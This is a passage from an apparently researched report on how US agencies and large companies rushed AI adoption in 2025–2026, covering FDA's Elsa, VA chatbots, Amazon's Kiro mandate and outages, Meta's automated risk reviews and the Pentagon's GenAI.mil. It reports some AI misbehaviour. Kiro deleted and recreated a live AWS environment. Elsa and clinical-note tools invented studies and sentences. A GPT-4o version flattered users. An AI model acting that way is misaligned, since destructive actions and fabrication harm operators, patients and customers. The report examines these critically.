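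The FDA may have done an assessment without publishing it. OMB's rules also may not have required one, since they require an impact assessment only for high-impact AI. HHS, the FDA's parent department, did not give that label to any deployed system in 2025, including Elsa. An FDA lawyer could argue that scientists, not Elsa, make the decisions. That argument is weaker when Elsa is used to choose which companies to inspect, because inspectors may never notice a company it leaves off the list.

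The only firm requirement on record for Elsa was the commissioner's deadline, which the agency met early. Elsa therefore can't count as a case where a sequencing rule was followed, and it isn't clearly one where a rule was set aside.

#### What staff found

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that two days after launch, some employees said Elsa was accurate and helpful with daily tasks, while others said it gave wrong answers. Staff told the health news site STAT that the launch was rushed. *FDA claims victory with "Elsa" AI tool launch* (Jeffrey) reports that the announcement surprised even the team managing Elsa, and cites an internal email complaining that the system could not open hyperlinks or copy and paste.

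More serious complaints followed in July, when CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounted that three had found Elsa useful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies and misrepresented real research. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another complained that the extra vigilance took up time.

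Six people's accounts can't establish an error rate for a tool used by thousands, and the six may have been unusually unhappy or careful. Their complaints are credible mainly because officials agreed that such errors could happen. In June, Walsh had told a conference that when Elsa worked on documents, "It can't hallucinate". He then clarified that this held only if staff used it with document libraries and forced it to cite them, and that otherwise it could make things up, as any language model can. Even the narrower claim was too strong. Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician, told BioSpace that tying a model to documents reduces such errors but can make the remaining ones harder to spot.

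Makary told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns, and pointed out that use of Elsa and training in it were voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Voluntary use protects staff who distrust the tool, but it does less to protect a drug company or patient whose file goes to a reviewer who trusts it too much. Makary had also said that Elsa would transform drug approval, but he told CNN that most staff were using it to find studies and summarize meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

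The modest description was closer to what Elsa could do in 2025. It had no internet access, and early users noticed that its training data stopped at April 2024. Futurism reported that employees had told CNN that Elsa lacked the documents needed for drug reviews and couldn't answer basic questions, such as how many times a company had filed for approval. Staff had to supply the documents. This made Elsa less useful, but it also limited the damage from its errors, because an employee who had just uploaded a file could easily notice a bad summary of it.

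#### Wider use and wider reach

The FDA has since removed several of those limits. In December 2025 it added AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for work including pre-market reviews and inspections. It reported then that more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily. By May 2026 more than 80% of staff were using generative AI, according to SamSearch's *FDA Enhances Operational Efficiency with AI Tool Elsa 4.0 Upgrade*.

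That month the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and linked it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that staff no longer have to upload documents for each chat. Walsh said that now "Elsa sits on top of our data", according to MyChesCo's *FDA Expands Internal AI Tools With Elsa 4.0, HALO Platform*. The FDA had also replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so any accuracy findings from the 2025 pilot are about a different product.

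The FDA has even loosened the limit on Elsa's internet access. In 2025, Walsh called a connection "a big security risk" and doubted that Elsa would ever have live access. Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* (2026) lists web search among the new features, while MyChesCo reports that the FDA says the platform is not directly connected to the internet. Both can be true if searches pass through an intermediate system, but the FDA would need to explain how it resolved Walsh's worry that Elsa might leak companies' secrets.

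High voluntary use is decent evidence that staff find Elsa helpful. FDA officials also say AI tools have made handling public records requests about 85% more efficient, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Neither figure measures whether Elsa summarizes a drug company's trial correctly. The FDA could settle much of the argument by testing Elsa on a sample of old files and publishing how its answers compare with those of experienced reviewers.

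Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, the people who ordered and built the tool, had all left by July 2026, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). In the same piece, Tala Fakhouri, an industry specialist in AI regulation, said it was unclear who was now in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

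### Chat tools in VA hospitals

The trouble at VA began with a tool's label. Staff may use two general chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste in notes or a transcript and ask for a summary or a draft entry for the patient's record.

In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General judged this serious enough to issue a warning before finishing its investigation. Its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two small offices, one with three employees, were running the effort through an informal collaboration and had not coordinated the rollout with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

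The full report followed on 11 June. VA had not labeled either chatbot high-impact, so OMB's required safeguards did not apply to them before or after the April deadline. VA did give that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It tested the scribe before deployment, assessed its impact and monitored it. A doctor could get much the same draft from Copilot Chat without those safeguards.

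VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a medical record. The inspectors have the better argument, because OMB's definition depends on what a tool is used for. A general assistant that is harmless for drafting emails can become a clinical tool when a doctor pastes in a patient's history. VA seems to have classified the chatbots without considering that kind of use.

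#### How widely clinicians used them

VA had no means of measuring how many clinicians used the chatbots for patient care, so the inspectors used indirect evidence. Over 90 days, 10,997 people were active on an internal discussion site about VA GPT, though they included staff who never treat patients. On an app where employees shared their instructions to the chatbots, 79 of the 135 entries were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing. A shared instruction may have one user or hundreds, so these counts are better evidence of what clinicians wanted from the tools than of how often they used them.

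The likely error rate is also uncertain. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites an outside study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences were made up. Of those, 44% were serious, meaning they could affect care if nobody corrected them, or about seven in every 1,000 sentences written. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences in the source, and 17% of those omissions were serious. A tired doctor is less likely to notice a missing allergy than an invented one. The study did not test VA's tools, but it found that the wording of the instructions given to the AI made a large difference, which is one reason to test the instructions that VA staff were sharing.

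VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in them. This does not show that AI caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and the records do not show which notes a chatbot had drafted. The patient safety center had asked to add a category in 2025 but had not received a decision.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interviews and documents. They gave it instructions that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the originals. VA had not set up a similar process for the clinicians.

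#### The department's response

One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to cut bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That fairly describes part of OMB's memo, which orders agencies to remove needless barriers, but the memo also requires precautions in proportion to the risk. VA's leaders favored rapid access over safeguards they considered impractical. There is a real case for access, since paperwork takes up time that doctors could spend with patients.

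After the January warning, VA added the patient safety center to its AI review committee and began work on an AI category for incident reports. In its May reply to a draft of the full report, VA accepted two of the three recommendations and the third "in principle". It promised guidance on clinical use of general chatbots, including performance tests and impact assessments before deployment, and penalties for misuse. The target date is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI.

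The plan for that guidance does not suspend or narrow clinical use in the meantime. VA also turned on web search in Copilot Chat after the inspectors had examined it. On this evidence, VA put the tools into use first and is reviewing them while staff use them. In April, VA reported on every safeguard for 90 high-impact systems, but it left its most general tools off that list.

### Who is left to check

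Officials at both agencies defended their chatbots by saying that trained people check the output. Walsh said that anything leaving the FDA passes before "a lot of eyes". This defense depends on the agencies having enough trained people with time to check.

The FDA lost thousands of employees in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Shortages like this are a strong reason to adopt AI, but they also make it harder to supervise. A reviewer with twice the files will rely more on summaries and check fewer of them. Rodman warned that even people who aren't rushed are poor at checking AI output because they tend to trust it.

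Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person involved in AI tasks was "untenable" after cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back.

Rojas was more cautious than his quotation suggests. He would let agents run without a person only with minimal access, on a network that staff had analyzed and were monitoring continuously, and he called for more regulation of AI. He works in computer security, where software can often detect and undo errors. The same approach would fail for a benefit claim or a medical note, because network monitoring cannot detect that a well-written sentence about a patient is false. For high-impact AI, it would also conflict with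 OMB's requirement for human oversight. His remark was not department policy, but staffing plans elsewhere may already imply that AI will run without a person overseeing it.

Others at the conference disagreed with him or had found a way around the problem. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep people involved and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Users could spend some of that time checking its work, provided managers don't treat the saving as a reason to cut more jobs.

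Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said her team gives each AI experiment a lot of support and often receives more proposals from staff than it can take on.

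## Companies that required staff to use AI tools, 2025 to 2026

Executives at several large companies worried that employees were using AI too little, and in 2025 and 2026 they made using it a job requirement. OMB's rules do not cover private employers, and there is no public inventory of their AI use, so most of the evidence comes from leaked memos, executives' own accounts and company rebuttals.

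### Targets, token counts and a Saturday meeting

Some chief executives only stated an expectation. Toby Lütke of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told employees in a memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). By September 2026, Lütke was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to review.

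Other companies measure how much their staff use AI. AI vendors usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so an employer can see how much each engineer uses. Uber classes engineers who use AI agents at least 20 days a month as "power users". In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) reports that these engineers propose 52% more code changes than those who use AI less, but notes that Uber's figures leave out quality. The busiest engineers may also be the keenest on AI, in which case the tools explain only part of the gap.

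When managers use these counts to judge people, engineers who distrust a tool have a personal reason to use it anyway. A manager at Meta told Orosz that each engineer's token use was now considered in performance reviews. High or low use meant little by itself, but an engineer who seemed to achieve little and also used few tokens looked like an obvious low performer.

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, bought licenses for two AI coding assistants. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, heard that getting every engineer started might take several quarters, so he told them to start by the end of the week and called a Saturday meeting for anyone who missed the deadline. He said on a podcast in 2025 that some had a good reason and that those who didn't were fired.

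Armstrong ordered engineers to "onboard", but told them they need not use the tools daily "until we do some training" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*). It therefore goes slightly too far to say, as accounts often do, that people lost their jobs for refusing to use AI. Armstrong is also the only source for the firings. He did not say whether the slower plan had included a security review, so the case shows how abruptly an organization can mandate deployment, but not that this mandate took effect before a review was finished.

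### Amazon's target and its own tool

Amazon's mandate is better documented, partly because Amazon has argued about it in public. The company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report that Telecomlive summarized in *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*.

Amazon also steered its engineers toward Kiro, a coding agent it had released in July 2025 that could change a system itself as well as suggest code. In a November memo, the company told them it did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools", according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). They could keep using the tools they already had.

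Amazon did review outside tools. In October 2025, after an assessment of about six months, it marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use", according to a Reuters passage quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Tells Its Engineers* (2025). It gave Anthropic's Claude Code the same label, then quickly reversed the decision after a reporter asked about it. Amazon has not said whether it applied the labels because of security problems or to protect Kiro, but the quick reversal makes it less likely that the Claude Code label came from a careful review.

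Some of the pressure on these decisions came from employees, who kept asking for Claude and Codex. Amazon eventually gave them access to both, Tangermann reported in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. If the six-month assessment had found a real fault in Codex, outsiders do not know whether anyone fixed it before employees got access. Other employees wanted more caution. More than 1,000 signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, demanding "a responsible rollout of AI".

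### The environment that Kiro deleted

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup that ran Cost Explorer, a service customers use to see their AWS spending. The Decoder reported that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours.

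Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event had affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

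Amazon is right that this was a small event. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS bills, objected that "one of 39 regions" understates the failure, because the service had failed throughout AWS's separate system in mainland China (Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). Even so, customers lost a spending report, not their data or websites.

Blame is harder to assign. Amazon's statement disputes what caused the interruption but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. A person with the same permissions could have deleted it by hand, so the access settings were a fault. But few engineers would try to fix a billing tool by deleting the system it runs on, so permissions that are safe enough for a careful person may be too broad for an agent. Orosz also holds the engineer responsible, but points out that agents can do damage in ways developers do not expect.

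Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the incident, when Kiro had been available for five months. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the second incident had affected AWS "entirely false".

### "Not yet fully established"

On 5 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". It was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

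Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's stores, asked engineers to attend the 10 March session of a normally optional weekly meeting. The briefing note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

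Amazon had set a target for how many developers should use AI, and a senior executive acknowledged in a note that the safeguards for some of that use were unfinished. That acknowledgment is the most useful evidence about the order of events. No written Amazon rule requiring the safeguards to come first has surfaced, so nobody can be shown to have broken one.

Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg. The deletion resembles the disputed edits to Google's risk evaluation of Bard. As with those edits, the author may simply have decided that the first draft was wrong.

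The note also introduced a rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, the Financial Times reported. Amazon already had ordinary code review, but a separate approval for AI output was new, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

### What Amazon denied

Amazon published its rebuttal on 11 March, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI "false".

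Amazon's denials cover less than the note did. Amazon was discussing incidents from a single week, while the note described a trend over months. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes", since an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice may type every command themselves. And Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" seems hard to reconcile with its own account of the bad advice.

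Still, the rebuttal corrects an impression many readers probably took from the coverage. The note did not name the incidents to be discussed at the meeting, and nothing published connects AI to the six-hour failure on 5 March. Amazon has given the only specific account of how AI contributed to any of that week's incidents, and in that account an out-of-date wiki and a weak barrier did as much harm as the tool.

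The Financial Times and Amazon contradict each other on whether junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that they did not. The Financial Times had seen the note but paraphrased the rule instead of quoting it. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or the rule may have applied to fewer systems than the newspaper's report implied.

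### Did the rule last?

The evidence is better for a temporary Amazon rule that did not single out AI. Business Insider reported from internal documents that Amazon had ordered a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 of its most important retail systems. NDTV reported that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The reset was meant to add "controlled friction" while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

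There is no public evidence that the reset continued past early June, ninety days after the March meeting, or that the AI sign-off rule was in force at any time after Amazon denied it. Of the three measures, Amazon has publicly confirmed only the peer review that AWS introduced after December.

A sign-off rule might not last, partly because it takes up so much of senior engineers' time. If a senior engineer supervises five juniors who each make four AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the checking would take five hours a day. Amazon had also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn mocked the plan to rely on peer review after such cuts, comparing it to firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers.

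Careful checking also needs concentration, which AI may reduce. ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software, analyzed 164,000 workers and found that their uninterrupted time for focused work fell 9% after they adopted AI tools, while time spent on email and messaging more than doubled. Roytburg cites the analysis from the Wall Street Journal. The analysis did not measure whether the workers were required to use AI or whether anyone had reviewed the tools.

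### Was the mandate to blame?

The evidence indicates that Amazon engineers were using AI on important systems before the company had settled how to do so safely, and that an AI tool played some part in at least two later incidents. It is much harder to establish whether the 80% target caused either incident.

Determining whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others requires the failure rate for each kind of change. A list of outages isn't enough, because if AI assists 80 of every 100 changes and those changes are as reliable as unaided ones, about 80 of every 100 failures will still involve AI. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", but Amazon provided no data (The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*).

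Job cuts are another possible explanation. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes this too. The cuts and the push for AI overlapped, so it is difficult for outsiders to separate their effects.

Even a higher failure rate would not show that the mandate caused the failures, because many engineers would have used AI without being told to. In a GitHub survey of 500 US programmers at large companies, 92% already used AI coding tools. GitHub sells one of those tools, but the demand for Claude inside Amazon also suggests that engineers would choose to use AI. The mandate can be responsible only for the additional use it produced, and nobody outside Amazon knows whether the engineers in these incidents would have worked differently without a target.

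An internal Amazon leaderboard called Kirorank provided the clearest sign that measurement changed behavior. It scored employees on their Kiro activity, and some set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, describing it as a trial dashboard that it had never formally approved. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. The known harm was wasted computing, not an outage, but an engineer who invents work for an agent to score points is unlikely to check the result carefully.

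### A softer mandate, seven months later

Amazon kept the target, but it now counts engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code instead of adding up tokens, Tilo reported.

In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). It called the old measures, token counts and adoption rates, "deeply flawed" and said that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. If an engineer's work does not benefit from AI, the memo calls that "a finding, not a failing" and says the engineer should document why and tell a manager.

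This gives engineers an official way to say no, which earlier accounts of the mandate did not mention. Its value depends on managers, and the memo also told them to look at the 10% who use AI least and work out why. The memo warned that people who were not adopting AI were falling behind, and it did not make clear whether the measures count toward promotions.

The memo also gave no definition of good practice with AI, on the grounds that any definition "will likely look antiquated by this time next year". That is sensible for a job description but would be a poor policy for the safeguards that Treadwell's note had described as unfinished, because a procedure for checking an agent's changes to the payment system is useful even if engineers must rewrite it every year.

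### Meta's instant risk review

Meta changed its review process instead. For years, teams of human risk assessors had to approve new features and updates before Meta released them to users. They checked whether a change might violate privacy, harm minors or spread false and toxic content. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond (2025) that privacy reviews had been compulsory since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an investigation for NPR.

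This was a gate, and the assessors who controlled it did not build the products. Internal documents that NPR obtained in 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of the assessments. The new process had three steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
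3. The team confirms that it has met those requirements, then launches.

People still review some projects, such as those that involve new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review. The Information reported that Meta's privacy staff might also lose the power to delay launches, according to eMarketer's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

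Critics worried most about who now judges the risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and so more harm that nobody would catch beforehand.

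Meta responded that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the automated decisions. This is a reasonable defense of part of the plan, since most app updates are small and reviewers who don't have to approve a new button color have more time to assess a feature aimed at teenagers. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, argued that companies need to use more AI if they want both speed and quality, but that humans must check it. Krieger also saw room for some automation.

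The defense is weaker for sensitive areas. The documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. The audits help less than the old approval did, because an auditor may not find a bad decision until the feature has reached billions of people. The people who want to launch a feature fill in the questionnaire, as in Canada's impact assessment, but Canada makes departments publish the results.

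An instant risk review doesn't delay a launch, so for up to 90% of changes Meta would no longer have to choose between waiting for its reviewers and going ahead without them. It could truthfully report that every product had passed a risk review before launch.

Users in the European Union were to keep more of the old protection. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data there. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had required Meta to conduct privacy reviews, but did not stop it from planning to automate most of them.

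## The Pentagon's order to use AI at once, December 2025 to October 2026

Meta kept its risk review but made most of it instant. The Pentagon ordered its whole workforce to start using AI, and a month later it created a board that can waive many of the reviews a new system would otherwise need.

The Pentagon is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, so the evidence comes from its orders and announcements, a GAO audit, and people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

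### GenAI.mil and the order to use it

On 9 December 2025 a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers. It advertised GenAI.mil, a new site that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with a government version of Google's Gemini. Staff in one Army office wondered whether somebody had hacked them, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*.

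In a memo the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected everyone in the department to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Some officials had known for months that the site was coming, but others among its roughly three million intended users first heard of it on the day they were told to use it.

According to the department, the security review came first. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) said every tool on the site was certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and for Impact Level 5, its highest cloud security level for such data. Staff could so paste in material they should never give a public chatbot, although personal data remained off limits. Like FedRAMP's approval of civilian chatbots, this certification covers security, not accuracy.

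In its announcement, the department promised free training sessions for all employees. More than a week later, people inside the department told DefenseScoop that, beyond the ban on personal data, it had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training. These accounts could both be accurate if the sessions existed but few people had heard of them. But the order to start immediately had also gone to people who had never used a chatbot for work. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said he would not use the site until somebody told him how, and "in what specific workflows". Others wanted to know who could see their questions and whether the companies would train their models on them.

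The department and one of its officials also disagreed about accuracy. According to the announcement, Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The official told DefenseScoop that the tool drew on stored web pages by default, that this was "catastrophic for accuracy", and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turns it off. Searching the web probably reduces errors on general questions, but it is less suitable for a document that must rely on approved military sources, because the user may not notice that a claim came from somewhere else.

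Some early users were delighted with the site. An infantry corporal who used it to write standard procedures for his company said it covered things he had not thought of, but warned that people must check whatever it produces. A senior Army official called Gemini possibly the best model the department had supplied. Some of the angriest complaints came from an official familiar with the military's earlier chatbots. The department was shutting down at least one of those, so loyalty to the old tools may explain part of the anger.

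#### Adoption since the launch

Almost two months after the launch, a Pentagon official said GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. Every branch except the Coast Guard had made the site its main AI platform, and the Navy called it "the mandated platform". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said it had 1.5 million daily users, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

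The comparison in that headline is doubtful. The Next Web attributes the growth largely to the arrival of Gemini after a slow start with 80,000 users, but Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the first day. The 80,000 may be people who used the military's older chatbots. Use of GenAI.mil has clearly spread very fast, but nobody can use the 80,000 figure to calculate how much of the growth came from Hegseth's order.

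Most of the work is administrative, including job descriptions, meeting notes and budgets. Michael said staff can now draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. It is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft against the source documents. Staff built more than 100,000 AI agents on the platform in less than five weeks. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had published no error rates and no internal assessment of answer quality.

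### The January strategy memo

On 9 January 2026, a month after the launch, Hegseth sent senior leaders a strategy that covers office chatbots and AI for managing battles. The Department of War (2026) memo changes the conditions reviewers work under, mainly through its clauses on new models, "blockers", contract terms and money, though it does not abolish any review by name.

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with vendors to give staff the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He made the ability to do this "a primary procurement criterion" for models. The clause does not cover what should happen if a review is unfinished on day 30.

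If four vendors each release a new model every two months, reviewers receive 24 models a year and have at most 30 days for each, including installation. At OpenAI, testers did not find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into their work. A month may be enough to review a small update to a model the department knows well, but the memo sets the same target for a completely new one.

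In another clause, Hegseth orders leaders to eliminate "blockers" in areas such as data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. On a narrow reading, he objects only to needless delay in those areas. He also wants one part of the department to accept another's security authorization more readily, which can save a lot of repeated work at little risk.

In a speech three days later, Hegseth took a harder line. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers such as testing and authority to operate "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A security official who wants another month must then justify a delay that is itself treated as a danger to the military. The memo puts similar pressure on people who guard data, since anyone who refuses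 a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary.

Purchasing officials had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. AI companies usually forbid some lawful uses of their models, and Hegseth wanted models without such limits. The department would then decide which lawful uses are too risky. Its own reviewers would become more important, because vendors' policies would no longer provide a second check. GSA had proposed similar wording for civilian agencies, then retreated from it.

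Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as another main criterion for buying. He mainly objected to ideological tuning, which he said interferes with truthful answers, so the benchmarks might also catch some factual errors.

Finally, the memo ties funding to adoption. The department will decide which AI systems to fund based mainly on how much people use them and how they affect the mission. Military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review. Commanders therefore have much the same incentive as Amazon's engineers did under the company's usage target, but a commander may lose funding for a whole exercise.

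### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The memo's most direct threat to internal review is a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can also escalate other obstacles for quick resolution. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that this approach will "compress timelines for contracting, testing, authorization".

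Hegseth gave no list of what falls on each side of the line. Sorting the main requirements by who set them gives roughly this:

| Requirement | Who set it | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI principles and the plan for applying them | The department | Yes |
| Testing, certification and training beyond what the law demands | The department | Yes |
| Rules for autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | The department; the president ordered an update in June 2026 | Probably, within the president's instructions |
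| Authorization to operate | Congress set the duty to secure systems; White House and department policy set the procedure | Parts of the procedure, but not the legal duty |
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Congress | No |
| Privacy law and constitutional limits on surveillance | Congress and the Constitution | No |

The term "non-statutory" probably covers more rules than the board can cancel. A secretary can delegate only the authority he has, so the board presumably cannot cancel a White House rule, even one that no statute requires.

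The fixed requirements for GenAI.mil are mainly about security and privacy, because a chatbot is not a major weapons program. The last two rows include no requirement to measure how often a chatbot invents facts. If the department has its own accuracy test for such tools, the board could probably waive it.

The memo also omits OMB's conditions on civilian waivers, including the duty to publish a summary of each waiver. Unless the department discloses the board's decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived many safety tests or only some duplicate forms.

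Michael, as under secretary, is responsible for the board, and his office runs GenAI.mil. Since August 2025 he has also supervised CDAO, which includes the department's responsible-AI staff and used to report directly to the deputy secretary. He is therefore responsible for adoption, for the people who raise objections and for the board that can set the requirements aside. This should settle disputes quickly, as Hegseth intended. A reviewer who loses a dispute can take it to the deputy secretary, who receives monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving.

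### The department's reasons for speed

Hegseth's central argument is that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a rival's forces can find targets or plan operations faster, American troops may die because a useful system was still in testing, and no incident report would attribute those deaths to the review. GAO accepts part of the premise, noting in its audit that adversaries are investing heavily in AI in ways that threaten global security.

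According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Michael believes the department has historically deployed too little AI. He blames confusion more than technology. At a think tank event, he said that people did not know where to find the tools or what they could use them for, and that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that".

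Using new models may also be safer. Hegseth described them as getting "smarter and more robust every day", so a year-long review may leave staff with a less reliable tool than the one under review. An approved site also draws people away from public chatbots, which some personnel had already been using for emails and performance reviews. At least one official worried that military data could leak that way.

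These arguments justify a quick launch of an office chatbot on a secure network. They are less convincing for the whole of Hegseth's memo, because he compares two risks without estimating either, and which risk is greater depends on the system. A chatbot that writes a bad job description does little harm, but one of the memo's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. People could die if the Pentagon moves slowly on that project, but also if a system picks the wrong building.

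Michael's diagnosis of unclear rules matches what users told DefenseScoop in December, but his remedy follows from it less easily. The Air Force leader who refused to use GenAI.mil was waiting for clear rules, and a short guide on the first day might have persuaded him. The Next Web reports that the department clarified its directions and circulated examples of good use only after the launch, which was the wrong order even if the only goal was more users.

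The claim that newer models are safer is generally true over several years but less reliable for any particular update. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw one version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users.

### Grok

Reviewers in three parts of the government raised concerns about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the Pentagon went ahead with it. Most of the details come from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

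#### The warnings

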